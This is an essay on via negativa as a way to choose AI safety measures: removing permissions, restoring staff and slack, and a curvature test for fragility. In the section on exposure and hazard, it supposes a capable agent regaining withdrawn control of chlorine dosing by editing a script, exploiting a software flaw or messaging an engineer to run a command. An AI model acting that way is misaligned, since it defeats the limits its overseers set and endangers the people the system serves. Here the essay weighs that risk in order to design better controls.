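# Via negativa and AI risk: deciding which fragilizing practices to remove

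## What via negativa means and why it is applied to AI

Via negativa, Latin for "the negative way", is the practice of improving a system by removing what harms it instead of adding something meant to help. The phrase comes from theology, and Nassim Nicholas Taleb, an essayist and former trader, gave it this meaning in his 2012 book *Antifragile*. It can help people choose AI safety measures when nobody can predict well how a system will fail.

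A company might let an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, work on its customer accounts. The agent can read records, issue refunds and delete files, and the company worries that it will delete the wrong ones. The company could add a monitoring tool that raises an alarm, or it could remove the agent's permission to delete. The monitor may work well, but the company would have to find out how many bad deletions it misses and whether staff grow careless because it is there. If the company removes the permission instead, somebody must go back to deleting files by hand, but the company knows exactly what the agent can no longer do.

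Risk analysts distinguish a hazard, which is something that can do damage, from exposure, which is the extent to which people and systems are within its reach. Removing an AI agent's permission to access files reduces the exposure because the agent can no longer reach them, but the hazard remains because the agent is as prone to error as before.

### From theology to *Antifragile*

Negative theology describes God only by saying what God is not. Its most influential early author wrote under the name Dionysius the Areopagite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pseudo-Dionysius the Areopagite* describes him as a Christian of the late fifth or early sixth century who reworked the pagan philosophy of Plato's late followers. According to *How Negative Is the Theology of Dionysius the Areopagite?* (2023), the method denies that anything people say of God can be true, including that God is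 just, wise or good.

Taleb kept the preference for negatives but dropped the theology. Book VI of *Antifragile* is titled "Via Negativa" and has three chapters, on time, medicine and living long. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, Taleb argues there that anyone who intervenes in a system needs a model good enough to show that the benefits will outweigh the side effects, and that people's models are seldom that good. So a smoker should quit before looking for a wonder drug, because no drug they are likely to find will do as much good as smoking does harm. The same reasoning favors cutting out junk food before looking for a superfood.

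Taleb worries that interventions will cause iatrogenic harm, a medical term for harm caused by an attempt to help. For example, a surgeon might operate on a back that would have healed by itself and leave the patient with an infection. Similarly, a security update might crash the computers it was meant to protect.

The rule has an exception for the very sick. A patient with terminal cancer has little to lose by trying an experimental drug, while a healthy person who takes statins to lower cholesterol has much to lose if the trials missed a side effect. The case for leaving things alone is therefore strongest when a system already works reasonably well.

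### The argument of the 2013 letter

Taleb (2013) gives the most compact version of the reasoning in *To Stewart Brand*, a letter to the co-founder of the Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking. He starts with injuries. A person who falls ten metres suffers more than ten times the injury of a one-metre fall, and a big stone hurts more than the same weight of pebbles thrown one after another. In general, a thing that has not yet broken is fragile if one large shock harms it more than several smaller shocks of the same total size.

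When harm rises more than proportionally with the size of a shock, one large shock does more harm than several small ones that add up to the same size. For example, if harm grows with the square of the shock, one shock of size 10 does 100 units of harm, while ten shocks of size 1 do 10 units in total.

Taleb expects this pattern nearly everywhere because things without it would already have broken. Instruments record millions of earthquakes a year, most of them tiny. If a coffee cup took damage in strict proportion to each tremor, the small ones would have destroyed it long ago. Instead, small tremors only make the cup wobble, and the rare large one threatens it. Taleb concludes that people should split sources of harm into small, separate pieces, and that it makes no sense to call a thing good or bad without naming a quantity.

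The letter's argument doesn't support figures as large as the ones it gives. Taleb suggests that cutting carbon emissions by 20% might cut the harm by more than half, and that increasing them by 10% might double the risk. The first figure requires harm to grow faster than the cube of emissions, and the second requires it to grow with roughly their seventh power. He offers no data for either. If harm rose less steeply, the argument would still favor cutting emissions, but a small cut would bring much less benefit.

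Taleb argues that nobody can foresee the consequences of adding something new to a complex system, a point he credits to a theorem by the complexity scientist Yaneer Bar-Yam. But he thinks people can predict what will follow from removing something the system did without for most of its history, such as smoking, carbon pollution or carbohydrates in the diet. Human bodies did without cigarettes for a very long time, and that history is evidence of how a body will do without them, whereas no such history exists for a body taking a new drug.

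Taleb relies here on the Lindy effect, the idea that the longer something has lasted, the longer people can expect it to last. It applies to things without a natural lifespan, such as books, institutions and customs. People have read the *Iliad* for some 2,500 years, so it will probably outlast a bestseller from 2012. Taleb uses the effect to treat age as evidence and to put the burden of proof on whoever wants to disrupt an old arrangement. It is a rough guide at best. Astral Codex Ten calls the idea fun to think about but obviously flawed as practical advice, since it would have people read old studies in preference to new ones. Survival also shows only that a practice, such as the centuries-old habit of smoking tobacco, has not destroyed the people who keep it up.

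People can usually foresee the effects of removing a recent addition better than the effects of making a new one. The stronger claim, that nobody can foresee the effects of an addition, also goes too far, since engineers foresee the effects of many additions, such as a fuse, and some removals surprise everyone. The weaker claim fits AI fairly well because many uses of AI are a few years old at most, and the people who did the work before can still describe how it went. That evidence becomes less useful once a firm has reorganised around a tool and the experienced staff have left, because removing the tool no longer restores the earlier state. Much then depends on the baseline, the state of the system that people compare a change with when they call it an addition or a removal.

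### Why ruin changes the sums

A year after the letter, Taleb, the philosopher Rupert Read, Bar-Yam and two other co-authors turned the argument into a formal rule in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014). The rule applies only to ruin, a permanent loss that later gains cannot make up for, such as a gambler losing everything he could bet or a species going extinct. The loss must also be able to spread through the whole system. Where damage stays local and people can repair it, Taleb and his colleagues recommend ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They would use that analysis for small amounts of nuclear power but apply the precautionary rule to genetically modified crops, arguing that the crops can cross with wild plants and nobody can then recall them.

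The risk of ruin has to be calculated differently because a system must survive every year in turn, so the yearly chances of survival multiply. If the chance of ruin is 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving a hundred years is 0.999^100, or about 90.5%. A risk that looks negligible in any single year therefore comes to about 9.5% over a century. Halving the yearly risk to 0.05% lowers the risk over the century to about 4.9%.

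Halving a yearly risk of ruin from 0.1% to 0.05% nearly halves the risk over a century, which is a worthwhile reduction. Over a thousand years, the benefit is proportionally smaller, with the risk falling from about 63% to 39%. Taleb and colleagues conclude that anyone who keeps taking a small risk of ruin indefinitely will eventually be ruined with probability 1, so policy makers should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if it were inevitable.

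That conclusion holds only if the risk does not shrink over time. If the yearly chance starts at 0.1% and halves every year, the total over all future time stays below 0.2%. Which calculation applies to a danger from AI depends on whether people are steadily reducing it or leaving it in place, which is an empirical question.

A decision-maker can also go wrong by looking at only one year or one deployment. In an interview with Walker, *Nassim Taleb — Meditations on Extremistan*, Taleb gave the example of a single cigarette. Smoking it looks reasonable if its pleasure is weighed against its risk, but hardly anyone smokes just once, so the decision should be based on the activity rather than the single episode. An operator who keeps approving one more permission for an agent is in a similar position.

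Taleb and his co-authors also argue that no finite benefit can outweigh even a tiny chance of permanent destruction, which is harder to defend. They measure harm by how long destruction lasts, so permanent destruction counts as infinite harm, and any probability above zero multiplied by infinity is still infinite. Commenters on a blog post by the statistician Gelman (2015) attacked this argument. One doubted that benefits must be bounded if costs need not be, and recalled that Jon Baron had called the precautionary principle a case of omission bias, the habit of judging harm from acting more severely than harm from failing to act. Another complained that people see the dangers of action and ignore "the perils of inaction".

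These objections are sound, and treating every chance of ruin as an infinite cost creates another problem. A policy with a 0.05% yearly risk would score as badly as one with a 0.1% risk, so nobody could justify the effort of halving the risk. People choosing what to remove need to rank partial improvements, which they can do by comparing the probability of ruin over a stated period. This measure also works when doing nothing carries its own risk of ruin.

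### Carrying the argument over to AI

Taleb's letter deals with crops, carbon and nuclear power, and his remarks touching on AI in early 2025 were about share prices. That January, the Chinese start-up DeepSeek showed that it could develop AI at lower cost, and shares in the chip maker Nvidia fell 17% in a day. Fortune (2025) carried his comment to Bloomberg News that this was "the beginning of an adjustment of people to reality", and that later falls might be two or three times as large. A second Fortune (2025) article quoted him on how fragile the economy had become by depending on very few stocks. This argument about fragility concerns investors' wealth and doesn't help an operator decide what to remove from an AI system.

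Others have applied the related idea of precaution to AI. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching site at the University of Texas, treats the European Union's AI Act as an official application of the precautionary principle. Precaution overlaps with via negativa but is not the same, since a cautious regulator may well respond to a risk by adding audits and paperwork rather than by removing something.

Anyone who applies via negativa to AI has to assemble the case from several fields. Taleb supplies the account of fragility and ruin. The rest comes from psychologists and engineers who study how people work with automation, from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of accidents, and from research on spare capacity and on regulation. Most of this work doesn't use the term via negativa, and some of it is older than modern AI.

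The case depends on identifying fragilizing practices, which are ways of building or using AI that make the surrounding system more fragile. Three practices are plausible candidates.

The first practice is taking people out of decisions. A human in the loop is a person who must approve an automated system's action before it takes effect, such as a loan officer who reviews each refusal the software proposes. Having such a person guarantees little, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. The officer might sign a refusal even though the applicant's file shows a good income. Another problem is deskilling, the loss of an ability through letting a machine do the work. For example, a pilot who leaves every landing to the autopilot can lose the ability to land well by hand.

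Organisations also connect AI to systems where failures spread fast. Engineers call a system tightly coupled when there is little time or room to stop a failure in one part from reaching the next. Trading programs that sell within a fraction of a second because other programs have sold are tightly coupled. Taleb and colleagues give the financial crash of 2008 as an example. Financial firms had grown more dependent on one another for decades, but economic figures from the 1980s onward were so steady that economists named the period "the great moderation". The weakness went unseen during these years, and when a shock came it spread round the world. For the same reason, a few years without a serious AI accident are weak evidence that AI is safe.

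The remaining candidate for removal is the practice of cutting slack. Slack is time, staff or capacity beyond what normal operation needs, such as one more nurse on a hospital's night shift than an ordinary night requires. When AI makes workers faster, a manager can keep the time saved as a reserve or cut staff until no slack remains.

Two of these practices, dismissing reviewers and dismissing spare staff, are themselves subtractions. Reversing them means putting people back, which appears to be an addition. Whether that counts as via negativa can be decided only against a stated baseline.

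Two practical questions apply to all three. The first is whether anybody can remove them, since firms adopted each to save money or time and their competitors may keep it. The second is whether "removal" is just a more flattering name for regulation. The technical result is the same whether a company removes its agent's ability to delete files or a government bans agents from having it, and Taleb accepts some state bans despite his distrust of the centralised state.

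## When removing beats adding, and what counts as removing

Anyone who wants to make an AI system safer should look for something to remove before adding a safeguard, because people tend to overlook removals unless prompted, and safeguards can create their own risks. Adding a safeguard may still be the better choice.

### How people overlook removals

The main evidence that people tend to add rather than remove comes from a 2021 *Nature* paper by four University of Virginia researchers, Gabrielle Adams, Benjamin Converse, Andrew Hales and Leidy Klotz. In one task, they asked people to make a pattern of coloured squares symmetrical by filling squares in or clearing them. Science News' *People add by default even when subtraction makes more sense* reports that 73 of 94 participants added squares and 18 removed some. The team also sorted 651 suggestions for an incoming university president.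 Scientific American's *Our Brain Typically Overlooks This Brilliant Problem-Solving Strategy* reports that only 11% proposed getting rid of a rule, practice or programme.

Those counts don't show whether people failed to think of removing things or thought of it and preferred to add, so the team ran a test with a Lego structure. A flat roof rested on a single brick at one corner of a wide pillar, and participants earned a dollar for making it steady enough not to crush a figurine below. Each brick they added cost ten cents. The cheapest solution was to take out the single brick and let the roof sit on the pillar, and 40 of 98 people did so. The researchers told another 99 people that removing pieces was free, and 60 of them took the brick out. As UVA Today's *When It Comes to Problem-Solving* explains, people in both groups already knew that removal cost nothing, so the reminder only brought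 the option to mind.

In other experiments, people removed more after practice runs and less when they also had to keep track of numbers on a screen. An engineer choosing a fix during an outage is probably as distracted as those participants.

Later studies support a weaker version of the finding. *People systematically overlook subtractive changes*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists a 2022 replication by Fillon and colleagues as successful, with 1,155 additive ideas and 297 subtractive ones. *People overlook subtractive changes differently depending on age, culture, and task* (Juvrud, Myers and Nyström, 2024) reports mixed results from 55 adults in Sweden and the United States. The Lego task showed a preference for adding only when people who both added and removed bricks were counted as adders. Swedes removed more often than Americans. The samples are too small to settle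 whether culture matters, but the results are a reason not to treat the habit as universal.

Whether people think of removing something also depends on the kind of problem. Barry and Adelina (2025), in *People overlook subtractive solutions to mental health problems*, asked people to advise someone with symptoms of anxiety or depression. In their first study, participants gave on average 2.8 suggestions to start or do more of something and 0.9 to stop or do less. In a later study, the gap nearly vanished when the person's only problems were harmful habits such as gambling, but it was wide when the person lacked something such as exercise. An AI agent with too many permissions resembles the gambling case. A control room left empty at night looks like it lacks something, so people will tend to add to it, perhaps with a second agent to watch the first. Participants also rated additive advice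 as more effective and more feasible, so they favored it only partly because they overlooked subtractive options.

Companies now ask AI models to propose such changes, and several models have added even more often than people do. Uhler, Jordan and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of solution efficiency and valence of instruction*, gave people and two older OpenAI models the same puzzles and editing tasks. People chose additive solutions 57% of the time in one study and 54% in another, compared with 71% for GPT-4 and 96% for GPT-4o. When removal took fewer steps, people added less but GPT-4 added more. GPT-4 solved almost none of the grid puzzles, so its choices there are weak evidence, but 95% of GPT-4o's correct grid answers were additive. Santagata and De Nobili (2024), in *More is More*, asked models to level two Lego towers of five and four bricks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet added a brick every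 time, but Llama 3.1 70B removed one in 98% of its answers.

Newer models still have trouble deleting code. In *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human*, Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues (2026) took 34 real software repairs in which the human developer had deleted something substantial, and added checks that fail if the deleted code remains. With these checks, the pass rate of four 2026 models fell from 63% to 42%. Some of the leftover code may have been harmless, since a repair can work without the deletion. In a separate set of 200 difficult tasks that required only deletion, the best model still failed about one in five. When the researchers gave GPT-5.6 Sol the exact lines to delete, it failed about as often, mostly because it deleted too much or added code. A company that asks a model to simplify a system should therefore specify exactly what to remove, then check that the model deleted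 all of it and nothing else.

People who do think of removing something may still hesitate to propose it. Hal Arkes, who studies decision-making at Ohio State University, told Science News that leaders who add people and money make friends, but "subtraction has serious downsides".

### How safeguards can add risk

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan replied in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards may make the sites less secure, and described three ways this could happen.

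Sagan's first mechanism is common-mode error, in which a single fault defeats several protections at once. For example, a new guard might secretly work for the attackers and know how to get past the others. If each guard has one chance in a thousand of being an insider, a site with 50 guards has a 4.9% chance of employing at least one, and a site with 200 has an 18% chance. The second mechanism is social shirking, in which each guard relies on the others to keep watch. The third is overcompensation, in which managers who feel better protected take greater risks.

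AI monitors can fail in the same ways. Suppose a monitor misses one bad action in ten. Three monitors that fail independently would all miss the same action only once in a thousand. If all three run on the same underlying model and have the same blind spots, together they still miss one in ten. The extra monitors do no harm by themselves, but a company that believes the one-in-a-thousand figure may give its agent riskier work.

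In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms. The results depend on the simulation's assumptions, so they show that backfiring is possible but not how often it happens. Redundancy often works, as with a second engine on an aircraft. Sagan's argument is a reason to check whether backups share a weakness before relying on them.

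The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, go much further and argue that AI safety measures as a whole may increase the danger. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher but won't prevent the fall, so it is better to refuse and let her break a few bones now than die later. The argument about AI has four premises:

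1. A serious AI safety failure will certainly occur, such as one that directly kills 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

If all four are true, people should not provide the safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues exempt measures that don't help a technology become more dangerous, such as sterilising surgical instruments.

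Optimists reject the first premise because they think safety can improve faster than danger. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety requires great precision, which causing damage does not. AI might help improve safety, but chance fluctuations would sometimes make the danger outpace it. These are reasons to expect an eventual failure, but they don't make it certain, and the argument depends heavily on certainty. Suppose harm grows with the square of an AI's power. Without safeguards, the AI is certain to fail at power 2 and do 4 units of harm. With them, it has a 10% chance of failing at power 5 and doing 25 units, so the expected harm is only 2.5 units. In this example, the safeguards are worth having whenever they bring the chance of failure below 16%.

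Another reply, aimed at the second premise, is that people can limit the damage when a failure comes. Cappelen and colleagues think such efforts face the same human limits, and they add that mitigation may spread failures out over time, which can raise the average harm even when the average date stays the same. If harm grows with the square of the year, a failure in year 5 does 25 units of harm, while an even chance of year 1 or year 9 gives an average of 41. But they concede that some measures can both prevent a failure and soften it, as handles fixed to the rock would help the climber up and give her something to grab if she fell.

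A third group of critics considers what happens after the first failure. Suppose a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving the village makes the first attack bigger, but it is obviously right. Cappelen and colleagues accept this and reply that nobody can be sure AI disasters will follow such a fixed sequence. This concession weakens their argument more than they admit, because it shows that the size of the first failure is a poor measure of total harm. They also doubt that people would learn enough from one failure to prevent the next, since their reasoning applies again to each climb. But that assumes the climber will climb the same way next time, which these critics deny.

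The argument therefore fails against safety measures in general, but it is a good reason to ask whether a particular measure will lead people to give AI more power before they have found its faults. A monitor has this effect if it persuades a bank to let its agent make larger payments. Taking away the agent's authority to make payments limits the harm its faults can do, but even that removal can backfire if the bank then decides the agent is safe enough for every branch.

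### Choosing a baseline

People can apply the rule "remove what causes harm" only after somebody says what the system is supposed to look like. Suppose a water company always had four operators in its control room at night until a year ago, when it gave their work to an AI agent that reads the sensors, runs the valves at forty pumping stations and sets the chlorine dose. The company dismissed the night shift and kept one engineer on call at home. Now it worries that the arrangement is dangerous. Rehiring the operators is an addition if the baseline is today's system, but it reverses a harmful removal if the baseline is the system of two years ago.

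Taleb recommends removing what has not historically been part of a system. The company ran its nights with operators for fifty years and with the agent for one, so by that test the agent should go, and rehiring the operators repairs the gap they left. The company could also consult its old night logs to get a good idea of what to expect. But the answer depends on how far back the company looks. If a keeper once lived at every pumping station, the control room is also a recent addition. The logs also become less useful as the network changes. Four operators may no longer cope if the company has since built twenty more stations expecting an agent to run them.

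The company could instead define a removal by exposure, as any change that puts fewer people within reach of harm. Withdrawing the agent's control over chlorine would then be a removal, whatever happened to the payroll. Bringing back operators just to watch the screens would not be one if the agent acts faster than they can step in. The company can measure much of this exposure by counting the households each control affects and the minutes before a person could intervene. Exposure also explains the problem with dismissing the night shift, which cut staff but left people more exposed. If a pipe bursts and the agent misreads the sensors, water may now flood homes for an hour before the engineer arrives. But tired operators make mistakes too, so the company has to weigh one danger against the other, which it can't do just by counting households.

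A third possibility is to ask what the company can undo. Its baseline would then be the last state in which both choices were still open, and it would remove whatever is closing one of them off. A month after the dismissals, the operators still live nearby and know the network. Two years later some have retired, and training replacements may take a year. Because rehiring them is easy to reverse and leaving them dismissed gets harder to reverse, a company that is unsure should rehire them soon. The same test distinguishes the agent's power over valves from its power over dosing. Staff can reopen a valve in the morning, but they can't recall badly overdosed water that people have already drunk. The weakness of this test is that it favours keeping options open even when one is plainly bad, and the company has to pay wages for operators it may never need.

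Exposure is the best baseline for deciding what to remove because it is most closely connected to the harm. History is more useful as evidence of what will happen afterwards, and whether a change can be undone is most useful for deciding what to do first. The water company should take chlorine dosing away from the agent at once, rehire some operators while it still can, and let the agent keep reading sensors and raising alarms. Rehiring adds to the payroll, but it counts as part of a removal if the operators can step in and so lower exposure, not just because the company employed them before.

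### Objections to removing first

A preference for removing new things can be attachment to the old ones. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a check for this in *The Reversal Test* (2006), a paper about whether people should enhance human abilities. When someone thinks that changing a quantity in one direction would be bad, they ask whether changing it in the opposite direction would be bad too. A person who says yes should explain why the present amount is best. For example, someone at the water company who opposes having fewer than four operators at night should also explain why eight would be no better. A good answer might be that two people can't watch the screens and answer the telephone during an emergency, and a fifth would have nothing to do.

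Bostrom and Ord also describe a double reversal test. Suppose a winter of floods makes the nights harder, and the company hires two operators to keep its service as safe as before. If it would rather keep them when the floods end, it probably should have hired them without the floods. The test applies equally to a manager who defends the agent's current permissions only because they are current. Bostrom and Ord accept that the cost of switching or the risk of a change can justify leaving things alone. A long record of safe nights is evidence about that risk, but the company has to produce the record, because the age of an arrangement is not enough.

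The legal scholar Cass Sunstein raises a different objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argues that strong versions of the precautionary principle, which forbid any action that might do serious harm, forbid everything, because every option carries some risk, including doing nothing. The agent might notice a burst main twenty minutes before a tired operator would, for example, and a company that removed it would lose that warning. Sunstein is right that a company can't justify a removal by listing only the dangers of keeping something. But it can often remove just the dangerous part. If the company takes away the agent's control over chlorine and leaves the alarms in place, it keeps the early warning. Sunstein also supports special precautions against catastrophic risks, so he and Taleb disagree less about ruin than about ordinary dangers.

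G. K. Chesterton gave the best-known warning against careless removal in *The Thing* (1929). A reformer finds a fence across a road, sees no use for it and wants to clear it away. A wiser reformer won't let him until he has found out why the fence is there. The water company should have found out why it had a night shift before dismissing it. The operators' job description may have mentioned only valves, but they also let repair crews onto the site and took calls from the fire brigade.

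Chesterton's rule now applies to the agent as well. Staff may have started to rely on it for things nobody planned, such as running the pumps when electricity is cheap, and the company should find out before switching it off. This need not take long, because the people who installed the agent a year ago are probably still around to ask. If nobody knows what would happen, the company can switch the agent off for one night with experienced operators in the room. The rule is harder to defend when something is already doing serious harm. If the company finds its agent overdosing the water, it should stop the agent before studying its purpose.

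### Removing exposure and removing the hazard

Withdrawing the agent's control over chlorine reduces only the exposure. To remove the hazard as well, the water company would have to shut the agent down or replace it with something less capable, such as a program with a few fixed rules. Reducing exposure is usually cheaper and lets the company keep most of the benefits, but it works only as long as the agent stays within its limits.

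Most hazards, such as a tank of chlorine, don't look for ways around the barriers that contain them. A very capable AI system might, even if nobody designed it to and it has no hostile purpose, because more access makes almost any task easier. Suppose the company tells its agent to keep the water within safety standards and then withdraws the agent's control over the dose. The agent can still edit a folder of reports, which includes a script that the dosing computer runs every hour. By editing that script, it could regain control of the dose. It might also find a flaw in the dosing software, since software in daily use contains many, as the rush to patch flaws in November 2026 showed. Or it could send the on-call engineer a plausible message at three in the morning, asking them to run a command.

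With such a system, hazard and exposure are not separate, because its reach depends partly on its abilities. A company that has removed a permission should therefore ask whether the agent could get it back. Disconnecting the dosing pump from the network, so that someone must set it by hand, is a stronger removal than changing a setting on a computer the agent can reach. If a system is so capable that nobody can list the ways around its limits, the only removal left is to stop running it or never build it, as supporters of bans on developing AI propose. Most companies probably have more to fear from ordinary mistakes, such as a misread sensor or a badly worded instruction, and removing permissions works well against those.

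### Adding stress tests instead

Some researchers borrow a different idea of Taleb's and want to make AI antifragile, his word for things that improve from shocks. Jin and Lee (2025), in *Position*, argue that testing a system once before release gives false confidence, because conditions change and a system that never meets anything new can lose its ability to cope. They want developers to keep exposing a system to rare events under controlled conditions after release, and to use each small failure to improve it.

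In their formal argument, Jin and Lee compare the plan that looks best, given a system's picture of the world, with the plan that really is best. Except in very simple settings, it is possible to construct a mistaken picture that makes a disastrous plan look best. They conclude that catastrophic failures are inevitable in complex AI systems, but the mathematics shows only that such mistaken pictures exist, and a particular system may not have one. This is still a good reason to distrust a single round of tests.

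Whether this approach conflicts with via negativa depends on where the tests take place. If the water company feeds false sensor readings to an agent running on a copy of its network, households face no added risk, but the same test on the real network could cut off somebody's water. Jin and Lee recommend simulated or small-scale tests with recoverable failures as a complement to existing safeguards.

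The approaches differ more in what happens after a test. If the agent reacts to a broken sensor by raising the chlorine to a dangerous level, Jin and Lee would have the company use that failure to improve the agent. The updated agent may handle the next broken sensor correctly, but the update may also have introduced a new fault, so the company has to test the agent again. Alternatively, the company can treat the failure as evidence that the agent should not control the chlorine at all.

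## Testing whether a practice makes a system fragile

A practice makes a system more fragile if it causes harm to grow faster than the stress on the system. Anyone who can estimate the harm at three levels of stress can check for this with one line of arithmetic. The check doesn't require an estimate of how likely the stress is, so people can use it without trustworthy probabilities. However, it can miss the worst failures.

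### A worked example

In a hypothetical online shop, AI agents change the software all day. On a usual day they make 100 changes, and the faulty ones take the shop offline for a total of 2 hours. On a quiet day with 50 changes, the shop is offline for 1 hour. On a busy day with 150, it is offline for 9 hours, because changes made close together interfere with one another and engineers take longer to find the faulty one.

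Going from 100 changes to 50 saves one hour, while going from 100 to 150 costs seven. To turn this imbalance into a number, call the stress x, the harm it does f(x), and a step up or down d. Then

H = [f(x − d) + f(x + d)] / 2 − f(x)

For the shop, H = (1 + 9)/2 − 2 = 3. A positive H means that each step up in stress adds more harm than the last. If H is zero, each step adds the same amount of harm, and if H is negative, each step adds less than the last.

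Suppose the shop had been releasing every change to all its servers at once, and now switches to staged release, in which each change goes to a few servers first and reaches the rest only if those keep working. The three kinds of day now bring 1, 2 and 3 hours of outage, so H = (1 + 3)/2 − 2 = 0. The fall in H from 3 to 0 is the evidence against releasing to all servers at once. An H of 3 alone would show that the shop is fragile, but not which practice makes it so.

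On a usual day of 100 changes, the shop loses 2 hours with or without staged release, so a manager who looked only at usual days would see no difference. If the shop alternates between days of 50 and 150 changes, it still averages 100, but it loses an average of 5 hours a day without staged release and 2 with it. H is the difference between the average daily loss on those uneven days and the loss on a usual day.

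The problem can be hard to see even in a complete record. If the quiet day and the busy day each come once in twenty working days, the shop loses an average of 2.3 hours a day without staged release and 2.0 with it. Few people would notice that 18-minute difference in a monthly report.

Traffic behaves in the same way. In *On the Difference Between a Large Stone and a Thousand Pebbles*, a draft chapter of *Antifragile*, Taleb (2012) points out that traffic is much slower with 90,000 cars one hour and 110,000 the next than with 100,000 in each. He roughly estimates that 10% more cars on a busy road can add 50% to the journey time. He also suggests a quicker check: double the exposure and see whether the harm more than doubles. The result depends heavily on the starting point. An engineer who took the shop from 50 changes to 100 would see the harm exactly double, and would miss what happens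 at 150.

### Where the measure comes from

Taleb worked out the theory with the mathematician Raphael Douady. Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, begin with a threshold K, a result so bad that people care about everything beyond it. They add up all the outcomes worse than K, weighting each by its probability and by its distance from the normal outcome. Fragility is the rate at which this total grows as outcomes spread out on the bad side. In symbols, Ω is the normal outcome, p(x) is the probability density of outcome x, and s is the average shortfall below Ω:

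ξ(K, s) = ∫ (Ω − x) p(x) dx, taken over all x below K

fragility = ∂ξ/∂s

Suppose the shop cares about days with more than 8 hours of outage. A 9-hour day is 7 hours worse than normal, so if one day in twenty is this bad, these days add an average of 0.35 hours of outage per day. If the workload becomes more variable and one day in ten is this bad, the average doubles to 0.7 hours. With staged release, no day exceeds 8 hours, so the average stays at zero.

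People can seldom measure fragility this way, because they would need the probabilities of very bad days. Taleb and Douady avoid this problem with their fragility transfer theorem, which uses a curve relating an outside stress, such as the number of changes, to its result. They prove that the result is more fragile than the stress exactly when, on a weighted average over the bad side, the curve bends so that harm accelerates as the stress grows. People can therefore study the shape of the curve instead of estimating how often bad days come.

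H measures the bend. For a small step d, a standard approximation gives

f(x ± d) ≈ f(x) ± d·f′(x) + (d²/2)·f″(x)

where f′ is the slope of the curve and f″ is the rate at which the slope changes. The slope terms cancel when we average the two outer values, and subtracting f(x) leaves H ≈ (d²/2)·f″(x). H therefore depends on how quickly the curve steepens and not on how steep it already is. It also grows with the square of the step, so doubling the step should roughly quadruple H. If H grows much more than that, harm accelerates even faster further out.

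Taleb usually applies the measure to payoffs, such as a bank's profit, where a lower number is worse, so the sign is reversed. If we write the shop's outages as −1, −2 and −9, H becomes −3 and means the same thing. Taleb and West (2022), in *Working With Convex Responses*, use the harm version to compare even and uneven doses of a cancer drug, so a positive figure indicates fragility there, although their derivation contains a stray minus sign. Taleb and Douady define H as a ratio, the average of the two outer results divided by the middle one. A straight line then gives 1 instead of 0, and the shop's outages give 2.5. Readers who compare published figures need to check which version each paper uses.

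### The test on banks and public debt

The version of the test that subtracts comes from an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, *A New Heuristic Measure of Fragility and Tail Risks* (Taleb, Canetti and colleagues, 2012), which was written to improve bank stress tests. These tests typically estimate how much capital a bank would lose in one or two bad scenarios, then pass or fail it. Taleb and Douady give the example of Dexia, a bank that got into distress soon after passing one. Under the IMF paper's method, a bank that has tested a 15% fall in the stock market would repeat the calculation at 10% and 20%. If its loss grows much more between 15% and 20% than between 10% and 15%, the bank has a hidden weakness.

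In the IMF paper, Taleb and colleagues tested 12 large American banks against a scenario of five years of almost no economic growth, then against somewhat better and somewhat worse conditions. Ranking the banks by fragility gave a different order from ranking them by their results in the main scenario. One bank had the second-worst result in the main scenario but was eighth or tenth most fragile, depending on which conditions were varied. Another had the seventh-worst result but was the most or second most fragile. For one bank, H was about −2 when credit growth, credit losses and income all shifted by their typical variation, and about −12 when they shifted by twice as much, a sixfold increase where a gentle curve would give a fourfold one.

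They also tested the public debt of seven countries. Because more debt is worse, a positive H indicates fragility here, and H was positive for all seven.

These exercises show that H contains information that a single scenario lacks, but not that it predicts failures, because the harm figures came from the economists' own models and nobody compared the rankings with how the banks later fared. Taleb and Douady assert that their method outperforms every common measure of risk, but offer no data.

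### Why a ranking can survive bad estimates

H can be useful even when the harm estimates are poor. Taleb and his IMF co-authors explain this by analogy with a faulty tape measure, which gives the wrong height for a child but can still show that the child is growing.

If the shop's log wrongly adds an hour of planned maintenance to every day, the figures become 2, 3 and 10, and H is still 3. Any error that is constant or grows linearly with the stress cancels out, because the errors at the two outer levels average to the error in the middle. If the log instead misses half of every outage, the true figures are 2, 4 and 18, and the true H is 6. But if the shop measures all its practices from the same log, every H is half its true value, and the practices stay in the same order.

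A probability estimate has no such protection. If a 9-hour outage happens once in twenty days but someone estimates once in two hundred, the expected harm comes out ten times too small. The estimate for the next practice on the list may be wrong in the opposite direction, because each rare event requires a separate guess.

Taleb and West claim that looking at acceleration removes precision errors of up to a factor of ten. That is too strong as a general rule, and Taleb and colleagues attach conditions in the IMF paper, including that the model's bias must not change direction. The error must also not vary with strain in a way that hides the acceleration in the harm. If the shop's monitoring crashes on busy days and records only 3 of the 9 hours, H falls to 0 and the practice looks harmless. Such errors are probably common, because records tend to be worst when a system is under the most strain.

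### Ranking practices step by step

1. **List the practices.** Describe each as something people could stop doing. "Agents release changes to all servers at once" is specific enough, but "we rely on AI" isn't.
2. **Name the stress.** As *Beyond Resilience* (2026), a paper on the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, points out, the same arrangement can be fragile to one kind of disturbance and benefit from another. Staged release protects the shop from faulty changes but does nothing about a power cut.
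3. **Estimate the harm at three levels, with the practice and without it.** Use the same unit of harm throughout and choose levels that are about equally rare, such as the quietest and busiest days of a month. Then compare H with what the organisation can bear, as the IMF authors compared it with each bank's capital.
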